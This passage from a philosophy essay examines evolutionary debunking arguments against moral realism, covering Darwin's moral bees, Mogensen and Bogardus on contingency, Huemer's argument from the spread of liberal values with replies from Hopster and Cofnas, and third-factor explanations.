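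The doubts about premise 1 mean that nobody can be certain that fitness fully explains these norms, but agreement between societies may still give the realist little support. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that fitness fully explains promise-keeping, in which case each society adopts the norm with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is true. Otherwise, societies track moral truth, and each adopts the norm with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If ten independent societies adopt it, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of only 1.25. A thousand societies would provide no more support than ten, because if fitness is the full explanation, their agreement is equally likely whether or not the norm is true. If the chance that fitness fully explains the norm were 50 percent, the factor would be 2.

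None of this is evidence against realism. If fitness would have produced the same norms whether or not they were true, people who had a good reason to be realists before they heard about the ten societies still have it. But anyone who became a realist only because the societies agreed would need another reason.

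## Whether other evolved beings would have different moralities

Street's argument would work even if every intelligent species evolved the same norms as ours. An older argument starts from the suspicion that they wouldn't. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, but he didn't expect that conscience to match ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

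Darwin imagined creatures that live like bees and think like people, and the idea alarmed his reviewers. Mogensen (2014) recounts in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* that Frances Cobbe complained that the theory made conscience the "provincial prejudice" of one little world. An anonymous critic in *The Edinburgh Review* thought society would collapse if people came to believe the theory.

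The philosopher Michael Ruse argued in *Evolution and Morality* (1984) that if our ancestors had been cave dwellers and not savannah primates, we might feel obliged to eat our children or each other's faeces, as some animals do. He asked about extraterrestrials in the title of a 1985 essay, *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), which Ruse wrote with the biologist Edward O. Wilson, suggests that an alien species might also consider parricide and a love of darkness and decay highly moral.

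Ruse and Wilson nevertheless expected human societies to agree with each other, because all humans inherit similar biases in how their minds develop. Their best example is colour. When speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart of the spectrum, the words fell into four clusters, around blue, green, yellow and red. The Dani of New Guinea, who had very few colour words, learned an invented vocabulary about twice as fast if it matched these clusters. A species with different eyes would presumably divide the spectrum in other places. If morality is similar, agreement among sixty human societies is no evidence of what another species would think.

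Ruse also gives a stranger example, in which beings believe they have a moral duty to hate everyone and cooperate only because they would suffer otherwise. Someone watching them trade might conclude that they shared our morality. But Ruse's own theory makes it doubtful that such beings would evolve. He thinks moral feelings evolved because calculating the benefits of every favour takes too much time and brainpower, and these beings would have to make those calculations.

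### The whale's tail

Ruse gives two arguments against objective morality. The first is that we could easily have evolved to believe something else. In the second, he imagines two universes that are identical except that only one contains an objective morality. People in both would have the same moral beliefs, so Ruse concludes that the objective morality is redundant. This argument doesn't require that anyone could have believed anything different.

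Mogensen distinguishes two grounds for debunking our moral beliefs. The first, which he calls *functional truth-irrelevance*, is that selection favoured these beliefs for effects that had nothing to do with their truth. The second, *phyletic contingency*, is that they reflect accidents of our ancestry. He illustrates the distinction with the whale's tail. Whales have tail flukes because flukes are good for swimming, but fish also swim well with vertical tails. Whales' flukes are horizontal because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down.

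Evidence of convergence counts against the view that moral norms are accidents of ancestry. We might meet three alien species, unrelated to us and to each other, that all think they should return favours. If the norm is an accident of ancestry, each species might have had a 30 percent chance of adopting it. If social life requires the norm, the chance might have been 90 percent. Their agreement would then favour the social explanation by 27 to 1, but it wouldn't show whether they adopted the norm because it was true or only because it was useful.

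A debunker who uses both grounds therefore has to say which norms each one covers. He can't claim both that any social creature would have come to value reciprocity and that we value it only because we descend from apes. He could divide a norm into parts, as with the tail, and say that selection explains why we have rules about property while ancestry explains why those rules give so much to individuals. Mogensen mentions the economist Herbert Gintis's guess that aliens organised like ants or termites would find our ideas of individuality and privacy curious, and perhaps incomprehensible.

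The division matters to Mogensen because he thinks that arguments from function alone fail. Even if moral facts don't explain why selection favoured a belief, he says, they may still help explain why a person holds it. So in his view, a norm that every intelligent species would share escapes evolutionary debunking. He suspects that norms of equality, autonomy and participatory government are not of this kind. Humans seem to be naturally hierarchical animals whose groups competed better when they kept hierarchy in check, and a species without that history might see no value in equality.

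Street's dilemma does not depend on such a list. Hopster (2018) points out in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that the dilemma would remain even if evolution could not have given us any other moral beliefs. Realists would still have to explain why the beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce are also the true ones.

### Believing otherwise by the same method

The contingency argument needs a reason why it matters that we might have believed something else. In *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, Bogardus (2016) offers roughly the following reason.

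1. Natural selection shaped our moral faculty to produce useful beliefs, and did not select it to produce true ones.
2. So if our species had evolved elsewhere or at another time, and had formed moral beliefs by the same method, we can't assume that those beliefs would have been true.
3. It is unclear whether we are better placed to judge than the many versions of ourselves who would have disagreed with us.
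4. So our moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge.

If your thermometer reads 80 degrees and mine reads 70, and I have no independent reason to prefer mine, it would be arbitrary to trust it just because it is mine. Bogardus thinks it would also be arbitrary to trust my thermometer just because it happened to read 70, if I learn that it could easily have read 80 in the same room at the same temperature.

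In another of Bogardus's cases, set in 1515, an elderly friend of Copernicus learns from him in confidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the friend had lived elsewhere, he would have trusted other experts and believed the opposite. He still knows that the Earth moves, because the testimony he actually has rests on better evidence. The argument therefore depends mainly on Premise 3, and whether it succeeds depends on whether we are like the owner of the thermometer or the friend of Copernicus.

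Bogardus thinks some realists can reject premise 3. Rationalists, as he uses the term, hold that we can grasp some moral truths directly by reason, without relying on gut feelings that selection has shaped. They can say they just see that cruelty is wrong, as they see that a friend has made a mistake in a simple sum. He believes this ability would be surprising in a purely natural world, so his title says that only naturalists should worry.

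It seems too easy to reply that we just see which moral claims are true, since a philosopher in Darwin's hive could say that she just sees that brothers must die. At least one side would be mistaking a strong feeling for insight, and we would need some reason to think that it wasn't us. Friends who disagree about a sum can check it by counting, but we and the hive's philosopher would have no similar way to check our moral claims.

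### Does it matter that nobody actually disagrees?

Bees with moral beliefs are hypothetical, and the philosopher Roger White doubts that a merely hypothetical opponent should worry anyone. Someone could always disagree with you, whether you are right or wrong, so the possibility is no evidence that you are wrong. Actual disagreement is different because it is more likely if your reasons are bad.

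Mogensen answers with a case he adapts from David Christensen. You are at dinner with seventeen people who are all better at mental arithmetic than you are. You work out that each person owes $43, and the others all get $45. You should clearly lose confidence in your answer. In a second version, you foresee what they will say and, before they have done the sum, use a ray gun that makes them all agree with you. Nobody disagrees, but you would be foolish to feel reassured. Similarly, a detective may know that Bob's fingerprints would be on the murder weapon if its handle could hold fingerprints. Mogensen thinks this is as incriminating as finding them.

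Mogensen concludes that a disagreement that is absent only for some arbitrary reason should affect our confidence as much as an actual one. White is right that the bare possibility of disagreement shouldn't affect it, but knowing that competent people *would* have disagreed if you hadn't used the ray gun is different. If Mogensen is right, it doesn't help us that apes developed a conscience and insects didn't, since that has no more to do with moral truth than the ray gun has to do with arithmetic.

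Bogardus puts more weight on how easily the disagreement could have happened. By that standard, Darwin's bees are not very troubling, because their ancestors and ours separated more than 500 million years ago. A slightly different ape would be more troubling. The restaurant case doesn't show whether arbitrariness or closeness matters more, because the diners' lack of disagreement was arbitrary and they could also very easily have disagreed. Mogensen separates the two better with a case in which God tells Western philosophers that, but for a volcanic eruption in China four million years ago, there would now be a large society that rejected one of their firmest intuitions about knowledge. That possibility is remote, but it still seems that it should bother them.

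We also know what the diners and the philosophers' unborn critics would have said, but we don't know what intelligent bees would say. The diners are good at arithmetic, whereas we don't know whether the bees would be good judges of morality. Mogensen argues, however, that we can't favour our own intuitions simply because they are ours.

We can calculate the effect of this uncertainty in a simple case. Suppose that human intuition and hive intuition about killing brothers are each right 90 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that ours is right would be 50 percent if we knew that the two disagreed and about 99 percent if we knew that they agreed. Someone who thought disagreement and agreement equally likely should therefore be about 74 percent confident in the human view, and someone who thought there was only a 10 percent chance of disagreement should be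 about 94 percent confident. So hypothetical disagreement can matter without being certain, but how much it matters depends on how likely it is, which is partly a question of biology.

### Could there be moral bees?

Street asked what morality would look like to intelligent lions, bonobos or social insects. Erik Wielenberg, who has his own explanation of how evolved creatures could know about rights, questions whether such species could develop a morality, in a reply quoted in Utopia or Dystopia's *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* Human children depend on adults for many years, which encourages lasting bonds between parents and help from other adults. Wielenberg thinks a species may need a history like this to develop a morality, and lions and bonobos have no nuclear families. Social insects differ from us so much that he finds it "hard to evaluate whether such a scenario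 is nomologically possible", meaning possible under the laws of nature.

Wielenberg claims only that the debunker hasn't shown that moral bees are possible. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss, whom Hopster discusses, goes much further and argues that a moral capacity can evolve only under strict constraints. These include high intelligence and sociability, a long life, dependent infants, pair bonds, group hunting and even walking on two legs, which changed the shape of the pelvis and so made babies more dependent. Counterfactuals like Ruse's may therefore be biologically impossible.

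The evidence for such constraints is thin. Schloss relies partly on the fact that only one species on Earth, humans, has developed a morality. But humans also have earlobes and very little fur, and we can't tell from a single case which features were necessary. Ants and honeybees organise large societies without pair bonds, and it isn't obvious why a species that lived like them could never evolve intelligence.

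*Utopia or Dystopia* objects that, if Wielenberg is right, humans may be the only creatures in the universe who can perceive moral truth. That isn't absurd in itself, since as far as we know only humans can do algebra. But we would expect any sufficiently intelligent species to be able to learn it, regardless of how its families are organized.

The reply also creates a problem for anyone who uses convergence to support realism. If only creatures that live much as we do can develop a morality, then all moral species will face similar social problems. That would make moral disagreement between them less likely, so their agreement would be weaker evidence for realism.

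Hopster says that different debunking arguments depend on different evolutionary details. Several other philosophers, including Enoch and Joyce, say that the details hardly matter, because any explanation of our beliefs that leaves out their truth would do as well. On Hopster's view, Ruse's argument requires that other moralities could easily have evolved, while Street's requires that evolution strongly influenced what we believe. If biological constraints fix the content of any possible morality, Ruse's argument fails, but Street's first premise becomes more plausible.

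That is right if the constraints determine what moral creatures believe. But they might only limit which creatures can think about morality. A long childhood, for example, may be necessary for learning anything difficult. In that case, the constraints would show no more about the source of our moral beliefs than about the source of our beliefs about geometry.

### Shared principles and different exceptions

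Perhaps every intelligent social species would have norms about helping relatives and returning favours, but would differ over whom they covered and when they lapsed. Under Hamilton's rule, for example, selection favours helping a relative if rB > C, where r is relatedness, B is the fitness the relative gains and C is the fitness the helper loses. For human siblings, r is ½. For a worker bee and her brother, it is usually only ¼, because male bees develop from unfertilised eggs. If an individual loses 1 unit of fitness by sharing food with a brother who gains 3, selection favours sharing among humans (½ × 3 is more than 1) but not among bees (¼ × 3 is less than 1). Both species could sincerely believe in looking after their family and still differ over whether to feed a brother.

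A realist might reply that the two species don't really disagree. The right way to treat a brother may be different in a hive, just as the right dose of a medicine is different for a child and an adult. Mogensen accepts that differences of this kind are harmless. The worrying kind is *brute* disagreement, his term for cases in which two parties answer the same question differently although neither has reasoned badly or is mistaken about the non-moral facts. To find out whether we had a brute disagreement with the hive, we would have to ask its members whether a human girl has a duty to kill her brother. If they said that killing brothers is a duty only in hives, we might not disagree with them.

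Mogensen expects they would often give a less accommodating answer, because moral feelings extend beyond the conditions that made them useful. People condemn sibling incest even when they know the couple used several kinds of contraception, and they want wrongdoers punished even when punishment will do no good. By the same reasoning, hive dwellers might be shocked by anyone who spared a brother, even in a species where sparing him did no harm.

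He finds evidence of brute disagreement among humans too. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona, whose children tied up birds and played with them so roughly that few survived. Young men on horseback competed to pull a buried chicken out of the ground and then tore it apart. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that animals don't feel pain, but found that the Hopi were *more* inclined than white Americans to think of animals as similar to people. One young man who enjoyed the game told him that animals feel as much pain as humans do.

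The second case concerns an exception to the rule against harm. In web surveys, people judge it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser gave similar dilemmas to rural Mayans in Mexico, who did not judge acting to be worse, although they agreed that someone who acts is more of a cause of the harm. Like the people in the web surveys, they thought it worse to intend harm than merely to foresee it. Mayans who lived in towns did judge it worse to cause harm by acting.

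These studies fit the idea that general norms are widely shared while their scope and exceptions vary. They don't show that ancestry causes the variation, since rural and urban Mayans belong to the same species and much the same population. Mogensen infers that if differences in social life can make human moralities differ this much, they would probably make ours differ even more from that of a species that lived in hives. The inference is reasonable, but how much more they would differ is a guess.

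Agreement on general norms would be only weak evidence for moral realism, because some of it may follow from the definition of morality. Mogensen notes that biologists count very different organs as eyes because they are all for seeing, and suggests that a system of norms may count as a morality only if it serves to promote cooperation and restrain competition. All moral species would then value some kind of cooperation, just as all eyes can see, and this would be no more evidence of moral truth than the trivial kind of convergence that McGrath described.

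Even if the agreement were not trivial, it would leave most moral questions open. A worker can't work out from "care for your kin" whether to feed her brother or kill him, or from "return favours" what she owes to a stranger. Hopster similarly criticises realists for relying on very general assumptions, such as that survival is good. Cheating and stealing can help people survive, so the assumption doesn't separate the moral beliefs that realists accept from the ones they reject.

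The general norms are also the easiest to explain without moral truth, as the tit-for-tat model showed for reciprocity. Agreement on a more specific question that social life doesn't settle would be better evidence of moral realism. It would be remarkable, for example, if hive dwellers who had never needed outsiders concluded that outsiders' suffering mattered as much as their own.

Mogensen thinks that species with very different instincts might all end up with concern for everyone. This could happen if every morality has to include some benevolence or impartiality, and if reflection removes arbitrary limits on it. He calls these remarks highly speculative, and we have no second species to test them on. The closest available test is whether human societies that began with narrow sympathies have widened them, and whether reflection caused this.

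## The spread of liberal values as evidence for realism

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer argues that nearly all societies have moved towards liberalism, partly because people came to recognise moral truths. He counts as liberal anyone who treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and rejects needless violence and coercion. By this definition, most people on both the left and the right of modern politics are liberals. Huemer argues that neither genes nor culture can explain the trend, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is correct.

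### The evidence for a trend

Huemer's evidence covers many practices. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for offences such as gossip and stealing cabbages, and tortured suspects to make them confess. Slavery was once common and is now illegal everywhere. Even democracies mostly barred women from voting until around 1920. By modern standards there were no democracies in 1800, but by 2010 about half the world's countries were democratic.

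Some of these figures are better evidence of people's values than others. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, points out that the murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although Americans were no more tolerant of murder then. He mainly credits better policing. Similarly, 13.4 percent of the skeletons of pre-Columbian hunter-gatherers show signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7 percent of Inca, Aztec and Maya skeletons. This is probably because people who moved to cities came under governments that could prevent murder, rather than because they discovered that it is wrong.

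The same may be true of war. A Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but couldn't trust their enemies. A man in New Guinea said that life had improved under the colonial government because he could go out to urinate in the morning without fear of being shot. Neither man needed to be persuaded that peace is better than war. The bans on slavery and torture are better evidence for Huemer's view, because governments had to decide that practices they had long allowed should stop.

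Cofnas also questions where the trend began. Anthropologists have never observed a nomadic hunter-gatherer group that lets one man give orders to another, and all such groups share the meat of large animals. If our distant ancestors lived this way, equality among the men of a society is older than farming, and its modern revival is partly a return to an earlier norm. Huemer's case therefore depends mostly on the extension of equality to women, other races and foreigners.

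Attitudes toward foreigners have become more liberal, but only to a limited extent. People used to think it glorious to invade other countries and enslave their inhabitants, and few would say so now. But the United States spends less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey of likely voters, 57 percent thought this was too much and only 6 percent too little. Huemer's trend is weakest in concern for strangers who can't repay it, which is one of the best tests of whether societies track moral truth.

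### A problem for adaptationists

Huemer argues against adaptationists, who think that people hold their specific moral values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce. Adaptationists could say that liberal values have always been adaptive, but then it is odd that humans lived for some 200,000 years before these values spread. Or they could say that liberal values are not adaptive, in which case selection may explain why people once admired conquest, but not why they stopped. Huemer is happy with this second option, since it discredits only the illiberal beliefs that he already rejects.

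The remaining option is that liberal values have recently become adaptive, but this would require liberals to have far more children than other people. For a heritable outlook to spread from 10 percent of a population to 90 percent in two generations, its holders would need about nine times as many surviving children as everyone else. Huemer sees no reason to think that racists in the 1960s had fewer children than their neighbours.

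Adaptationists could reply that the same genes have different effects in different conditions. People might have inherited a disposition to be illiberal when they are poor and threatened, and liberal when they are safe. Huemer objects that it isn't clear why selection would have favoured such a disposition, and that aristocrats, who were rich and fairly safe, were usually the ones oppressing everyone else.

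Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose theory Cofnas discusses, suggest an answer to the first objection. Outsiders could bring our ancestors disease or attack them, but they could also bring trade and mates, so it would have helped to be hostile in dangerous times and open in good ones. This is a plausible explanation of changing attitudes to foreigners, but, as Cofnas says, it doesn't explain why men began to treat women better, since men had never regarded women as dangerous outsiders.

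The direction of the change is as much a problem for adaptationists as its speed. We would expect selection to make people favour their own group, and Huemer thinks cultures encourage the same bias, because groups that inspired loyalty expanded at the expense of others. Yet liberalism opposes this bias. Attitudes to adultery have changed in a similar way. A man whose wife was unfaithful risked raising another man's child, so an evolved hatred of adultery is easy to understand. Traditional Jewish, Christian and Islamic doctrine made adultery a capital crime, but today it is usually only a reason for divorce.

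However, a debunker doesn't have to be an adaptationist in Huemer's sense. Street thinks that selection shaped people's basic tendencies but not every belief built on those tendencies, so she could agree that no gene explains the end of segregation. She would still need a cultural explanation of why so many societies moved in the same direction.

### How reformers might discover moral truths

In his own explanation, Huemer claims that people can know some moral truths by reason alone, as they know mathematical truths, but that emotion, self-interest and upbringing often lead them astray. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than the rest, though their moral views are rarely far ahead of their time. John Locke, for example, argued that governments should tolerate other religions, but not atheists, because he thought an atheist's oath was worthless. According to Huemer, such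 reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influential jobs, so they move society a little closer to the truth, and the next generation of reformers continues from there.

On this account, moral facts cause nothing. The injustice of slavery explains its abolition only in the sense that it made abolition predictable:

1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
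2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to think that slavery is seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The argument is weakest at line 1. Someone could just as well say that moral beliefs tend to adapt to the economy, that slavery doesn't suit an industrial economy, and that abolition was therefore predictable. Only historical evidence can show which tendency is real.

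It is also doubtful that more reflective people reliably have better moral insight. Huemer himself mentions that Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves. Aristotle was more reflective than almost anyone of his time, and he had plenty of influence.

### Explanations without moral truth

Hopster has replied to Huemer with several historical explanations that don't require attitude-independent moral truths. He first argues that the changes were not independent. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeals to rights. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Countries negotiated the contents of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations in 1948, rather than each discovering them separately. Galton's problem therefore applies to Huemer's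 evidence too. These connections make it less surprising that so many countries and causes moved together, although Hopster admits that they don't explain why the movement was in a liberal direction.

To explain the direction, Hopster points to causes that many societies shared. They became richer, healthier and better educated, and each change plausibly makes people less violent. Many also went through the Second World War, which gave governments an immediate reason to adopt the Universal Declaration.

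He adds that similar problems often have similar solutions. Industry and fast communication brought people of different ethnicities into regular contact, and a norm of equal treatment may help them cooperate. This applies the pressure hypothesis to modern history. The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to give in hindsight than it would have been to predict. South Africa was also industrial and multiethnic, and its government responded with apartheid.

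Hopster also thinks that demands for consistency drove much of the change. For example, if a friend asks a dog owner why he condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, he has to find a relevant difference or change one of his views. Women and racial minorities often argued this way, asking why they should not have rights that others already had.

But consistency doesn't determine which belief should change. A man who respects the interests of his own tribe will extend this respect to outsiders only if he thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two groups. Huemer says this judgment comes from moral intuition. Hopster concedes that a demand for consistency can also make people less inclusive, and he relies on the other causes, including lessons from history, to explain why it usually had the opposite effect. For example, Europeans who had lived under the Nazis knew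 what official racism could lead to.

If those Europeans learned that racism causes terrible suffering, a naturalist who thinks that wrongness consists in causing needless suffering can say that they learned a moral truth. Hopster's explanation makes Huemer's non-natural facts redundant, but it is a much weaker objection to naturalist realism.

### Why slavery ended

Abolition is the best test of these explanations, because it happened in every country. Huemer accepts that Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win the Civil War, but says it would be a great coincidence if every other country had also abolished slavery for its own local reason.

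Hopster's answer draws on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once there was a workable alternative to forced labour. People had objected to slavery on moral grounds long before then, without much effect. When market economies developed and employers could hire workers for wages, it became much harder to claim that society needed slaves. *The dynamics of moral progress* also uses abolition as its example, and concludes that changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions are the main driver of moral progress, though they are closely intertwined with changes in belief.

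The timing is a problem for Huemer if he thinks abolition followed soon after people discovered that slavery was wrong. But he can treat dependence on slavery as another source of bias. People who can't imagine running a farm without slaves have a strong motive not to notice that slavery is unjust, and wage labour would have weakened that motive.

Wage labour also can't be the whole explanation, because some people must have wanted abolition for other reasons. If slavery had ended just because it had become inconvenient, there would have been little need for a moral campaign against it, and slaveholders in the American South would not have gone to war.

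Cofnas thinks those reasons were self-interest and empathy, and he gives an example of both. In 1780 Bett, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, heard a public reading of the new state constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom, won, and became known as Elizabeth Freeman. Self-interest can explain why she sued, but not why the court agreed with her. Cofnas supposes that the state's strong abolitionist movement had made the court receptive.

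Cofnas says that free people joined the abolitionist movement because they sympathised with the slaves. Abolitionists distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships, and Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy. Cofnas argues that beliefs based on empathy don't track moral truth, because empathy evolved to make animals help their relatives and partners who would return the help. But the philosopher Colin Marshall thinks that empathy is a way of detecting moral truths.

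Stowe's readers were at least right that slaves suffered, which people who profited from slavery had a motive to ignore. So empathy can help people learn a fact that matters in most moral theories. Whether the suffering was a reason to free the slaves is a further question. Naturalists who identify wrongness with needless suffering can answer it, but non-naturalists have to show that the sympathetic readers also detected something besides the suffering.

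### Could morality be self-interest?

Cofnas explains the broader trend in the same way. Most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused and push back when they can, and their success encourages others. The French revolutionaries issued their Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1789, and two years later Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of women. The revolutionaries banned women's political clubs in 1793, and Gouges was executed during the Terror. If the male revolutionaries had perceived a truth about human equality, they perceived it only as far as it benefited them.

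Cofnas adds that people become more sensitive to violence as societies become more peaceful. European governments once burned criminals in public. Later they hanged them in public, then behind closed doors, and eventually many stopped executing anyone. Self-interest explains little of this, and none of the growing concern for animals, who can't campaign for themselves, so Cofnas has to rely on empathy and habit to explain these changes. He concludes that both realists and anti-realists can expect liberal values to spread, so their spread supports neither side.

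Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks this explanation helps a certain kind of realist. He accepts that Cofnas has undermined Huemer's argument for non-natural moral facts. But he points out that some philosophers, following Thomas Hobbes, think moral truths are simply truths about what serves people's interests in the long run. On this view, slaves who rebelled out of self-interest were responding to moral truth. Their masters also had a reason to give way, because oppressed people tend to revolt eventually.

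Such theories differ about why liberal behaviour is in people's interest. David Gauthier argues that rational people will accept fair rules as a bargain that protects them from the harms of unregulated markets. Arvan's own theory is that people can't predict their future well enough to know when lying or stealing will ruin them, so it is prudent to avoid such acts altogether. Arvan thinks historians could test these theories by finding out which mechanism made societies more liberal.

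There is probably some evidence that favours one mechanism for the reforms over another. But if self-interest did drive them, Cofnas would predict that too. He and Arvan disagree about whether behaviour is morally right *because* it serves people's long-term interests, and the history of the reforms has no bearing on that. Arvan compares his case to gravitation, where each observation that fits the theory confirms it, but these observations would fit Cofnas's view just as well.

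Arvan's view also makes moral truth depend on what people want. He calls it realism because he takes realism to require only that some moral claims be true, but it isn't the moral realism that debunkers attack. It is closer to Street's constructivism, and it has a similar problem with successful villains. In the village with the irrigation canal, the powerful families had a selfish reason to stop forcing others to work only if guarding the workers took a lot of resources. If it took few, Arvan seems unable to say that the families did anything wrong. He admits that some kings and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone.

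### A dilemma for non-naturalists

Huemer's opponents usually try to explain moral progress away or to explain it without moral truth. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, instead accepts that it is real and uses it against non-naturalism. He calls an influence on our moral attitudes contingent if it doesn't reliably connect them with causally inert moral truths. Conformity is an example, since people can conform to true or false beliefs. His argument resembles Street's, with these influences in place of natural selection:

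1. Contingent influences have shaped our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences are related to the non-natural moral facts or they are not.
3. If they are not, our attitudes have almost certainly missed those facts.
4. If they are, they must tend to give us moral knowledge, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to say so.
5. So we don't know the non-natural moral facts.
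6. If we don't know them, non-naturalism is false.

The speed of recent moral change, which is a difficulty for adaptationists, supports premise 1. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Leffler thinks social science should explain changes in moral attitudes, and he compares Huemer's explanation with the hypothesis that trade makes nations more peaceful by improving their opinions of each other. That hypothesis predicts when peace should increase, but Huemer's explanation doesn't predict when a reformer will grasp a moral truth or show how anyone else could know that she has.

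This complaint is mostly fair, although Huemer does make some predictions. If he is right, reforms should come in small steps, and reformers should be better at reasoning than the people who oppose them. He could also say that mathematicians know mathematical facts even though those facts cause nothing. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and he describes no such check on moral intuitions.

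If the argument works, it refutes neither Cornell realism nor views on which moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Cornell realists think that moral facts have effects, so they can say that slavery's injustice helped to cause its abolition. A non-naturalist could avoid the conclusion by denying premise 6 and admitting that he has no moral knowledge, but then he could hardly cite moral progress as evidence for his theory.

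### Is the trend reversing?

Huemer wrote that democracy seemed "poised to take over the globe", and it has since lost ground. According to Democracy Without Borders, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg counted 87 democracies among 179 countries in 2025, and for the first time in more than 50 years it did not class the United States as a *liberal* democracy. Democracies are still about half of all countries, as they were when Huemer wrote, but Re: Russia reports that about three-quarters of the world's population live in autocracies and only 7 percent in liberal democracies. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the level of democracy for the average person is back to where it was in 1978.

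Other liberal trends may be weakening too. SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* reports that governments are using repression more, including torture in some cases. But Staffan Lindberg, who led the V-Dem team, observes that this reversal is slower and generally less violent than those of the twentieth century.

These figures describe governments, and people who live under a dictator may still want to vote. But Huemer used the spread of democratic government as evidence that values had changed, so he can't ignore its decline. The figures don't bear directly on his evidence about slavery or women's suffrage.

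How much reversal Huemer's argument can survive depends on how strong a tendency towards moral truth he claims. Suppose that values become more liberal in any generation with a probability of 0.7 if he is right, and 0.5 if they drift at random. Each liberal generation then multiplies the odds in his favour by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and each illiberal one multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). Two centuries contain about eight generations. If seven were liberal and the present one is not, the record favours Huemer over drift by about 6 to 1. It would take four more illiberal generations in a row, or about a century, to turn the odds against him. In the long run, his argument fails if more than about 40 percent of generations become less liberal.

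A stronger claim would be easier to overturn. If the probability of a liberal generation were 0.9 on Huemer's theory, the same record would favour his theory by about 12 to 1, but two more illiberal generations would reverse the result.

Huemer can blame a reversal on bias, just as a historian of science might blame politics when a country rejects a good theory. But if he would say this about *any* reversal, illiberal generations are no less likely on his theory than on drift, and the trend is no longer evidence for his theory. He needs a way to identify the bias without relying on the illiberal beliefs it is supposed to explain. Censorship might be one sign of bias, because it keeps reformers from making their case. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025, more than any other democratic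 right. If censorship usually came before a turn against liberal values, that would fit Huemer's theory, but it would also fit Hopster's, since Hopster thinks moral change depends on who can take part in the discussion.

The turn towards autocracy is also awkward for Hopster and Cofnas, who don't defend the random drift theory. According to the V-Dem Institute, six of the ten countries that newly began to move towards autocracy are in Europe and North America, where people are relatively rich, educated and safe. Hopster says that anti-realists can easily accommodate such setbacks, but a theory that fits progress and decline equally well doesn't predict either. If a rich and peaceful country turned against equality after a free debate, both Hopster and Huemer would have trouble explaining it.

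## Third-factor explanations linking fitness to value

Huemer defends realism by arguing that evolution can't explain certain moral beliefs. Other realists accept the debunker's evolutionary explanation and argue that the beliefs it explains are probably true anyway.

In a *third-factor explanation* of moral knowledge, something other than moral truth explains why people hold certain moral beliefs and also helps make those beliefs true. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* gives an example with a similar structure. Leaves change colour in autumn as the weather gets colder, but the cold need not be what changes them, because the tilt of the Earth brings both colder weather and less light.

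For example, feeding children keeps them alive. Through natural selection, this fact led people to approve of feeding their children. It also makes feeding them good, provided that it is good for children to stay alive. Biology can't tell us whether that is good, so the explanation needs a moral assumption. The general pattern is:

1. Selection favoured moral beliefs that led people to promote some result.
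2. That result is good.
3. So actions that promote it are, to that extent, good.
4. So selection favoured moral beliefs that tend to be true.

Line 2 is the *bridging premise*, because it connects fitness with value. If it is true, Street is wrong to think that the beliefs that selection favoured could be true only by luck.

### Survival and pleasure

Enoch's bridging premise is that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good:

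1. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive and reproduce.
2. Survival and reproduction are at least somewhat good.
3. So actions that help people survive and reproduce are usually at least somewhat good.
4. So beliefs that approve of such actions are usually true.

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, illustrate third-factor explanations with the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Parents who believed this were more likely to feed their children, who then lived to have children of their own. If survival is good, the parents were right. Their belief was also what philosophers call *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been wrong. Feeding children would have killed them only in a world very unlike ours, and selection would have produced the belief in any world much like ours.

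Enoch's explanation allows that survival may not be the highest good, that it may be good only because it makes other good things possible, and that the survival of a very evil creature may not be good at all. He also thinks there is less to explain than debunkers suppose, because people often get morality wrong. If selection brought some beliefs near the truth, people could then improve on them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

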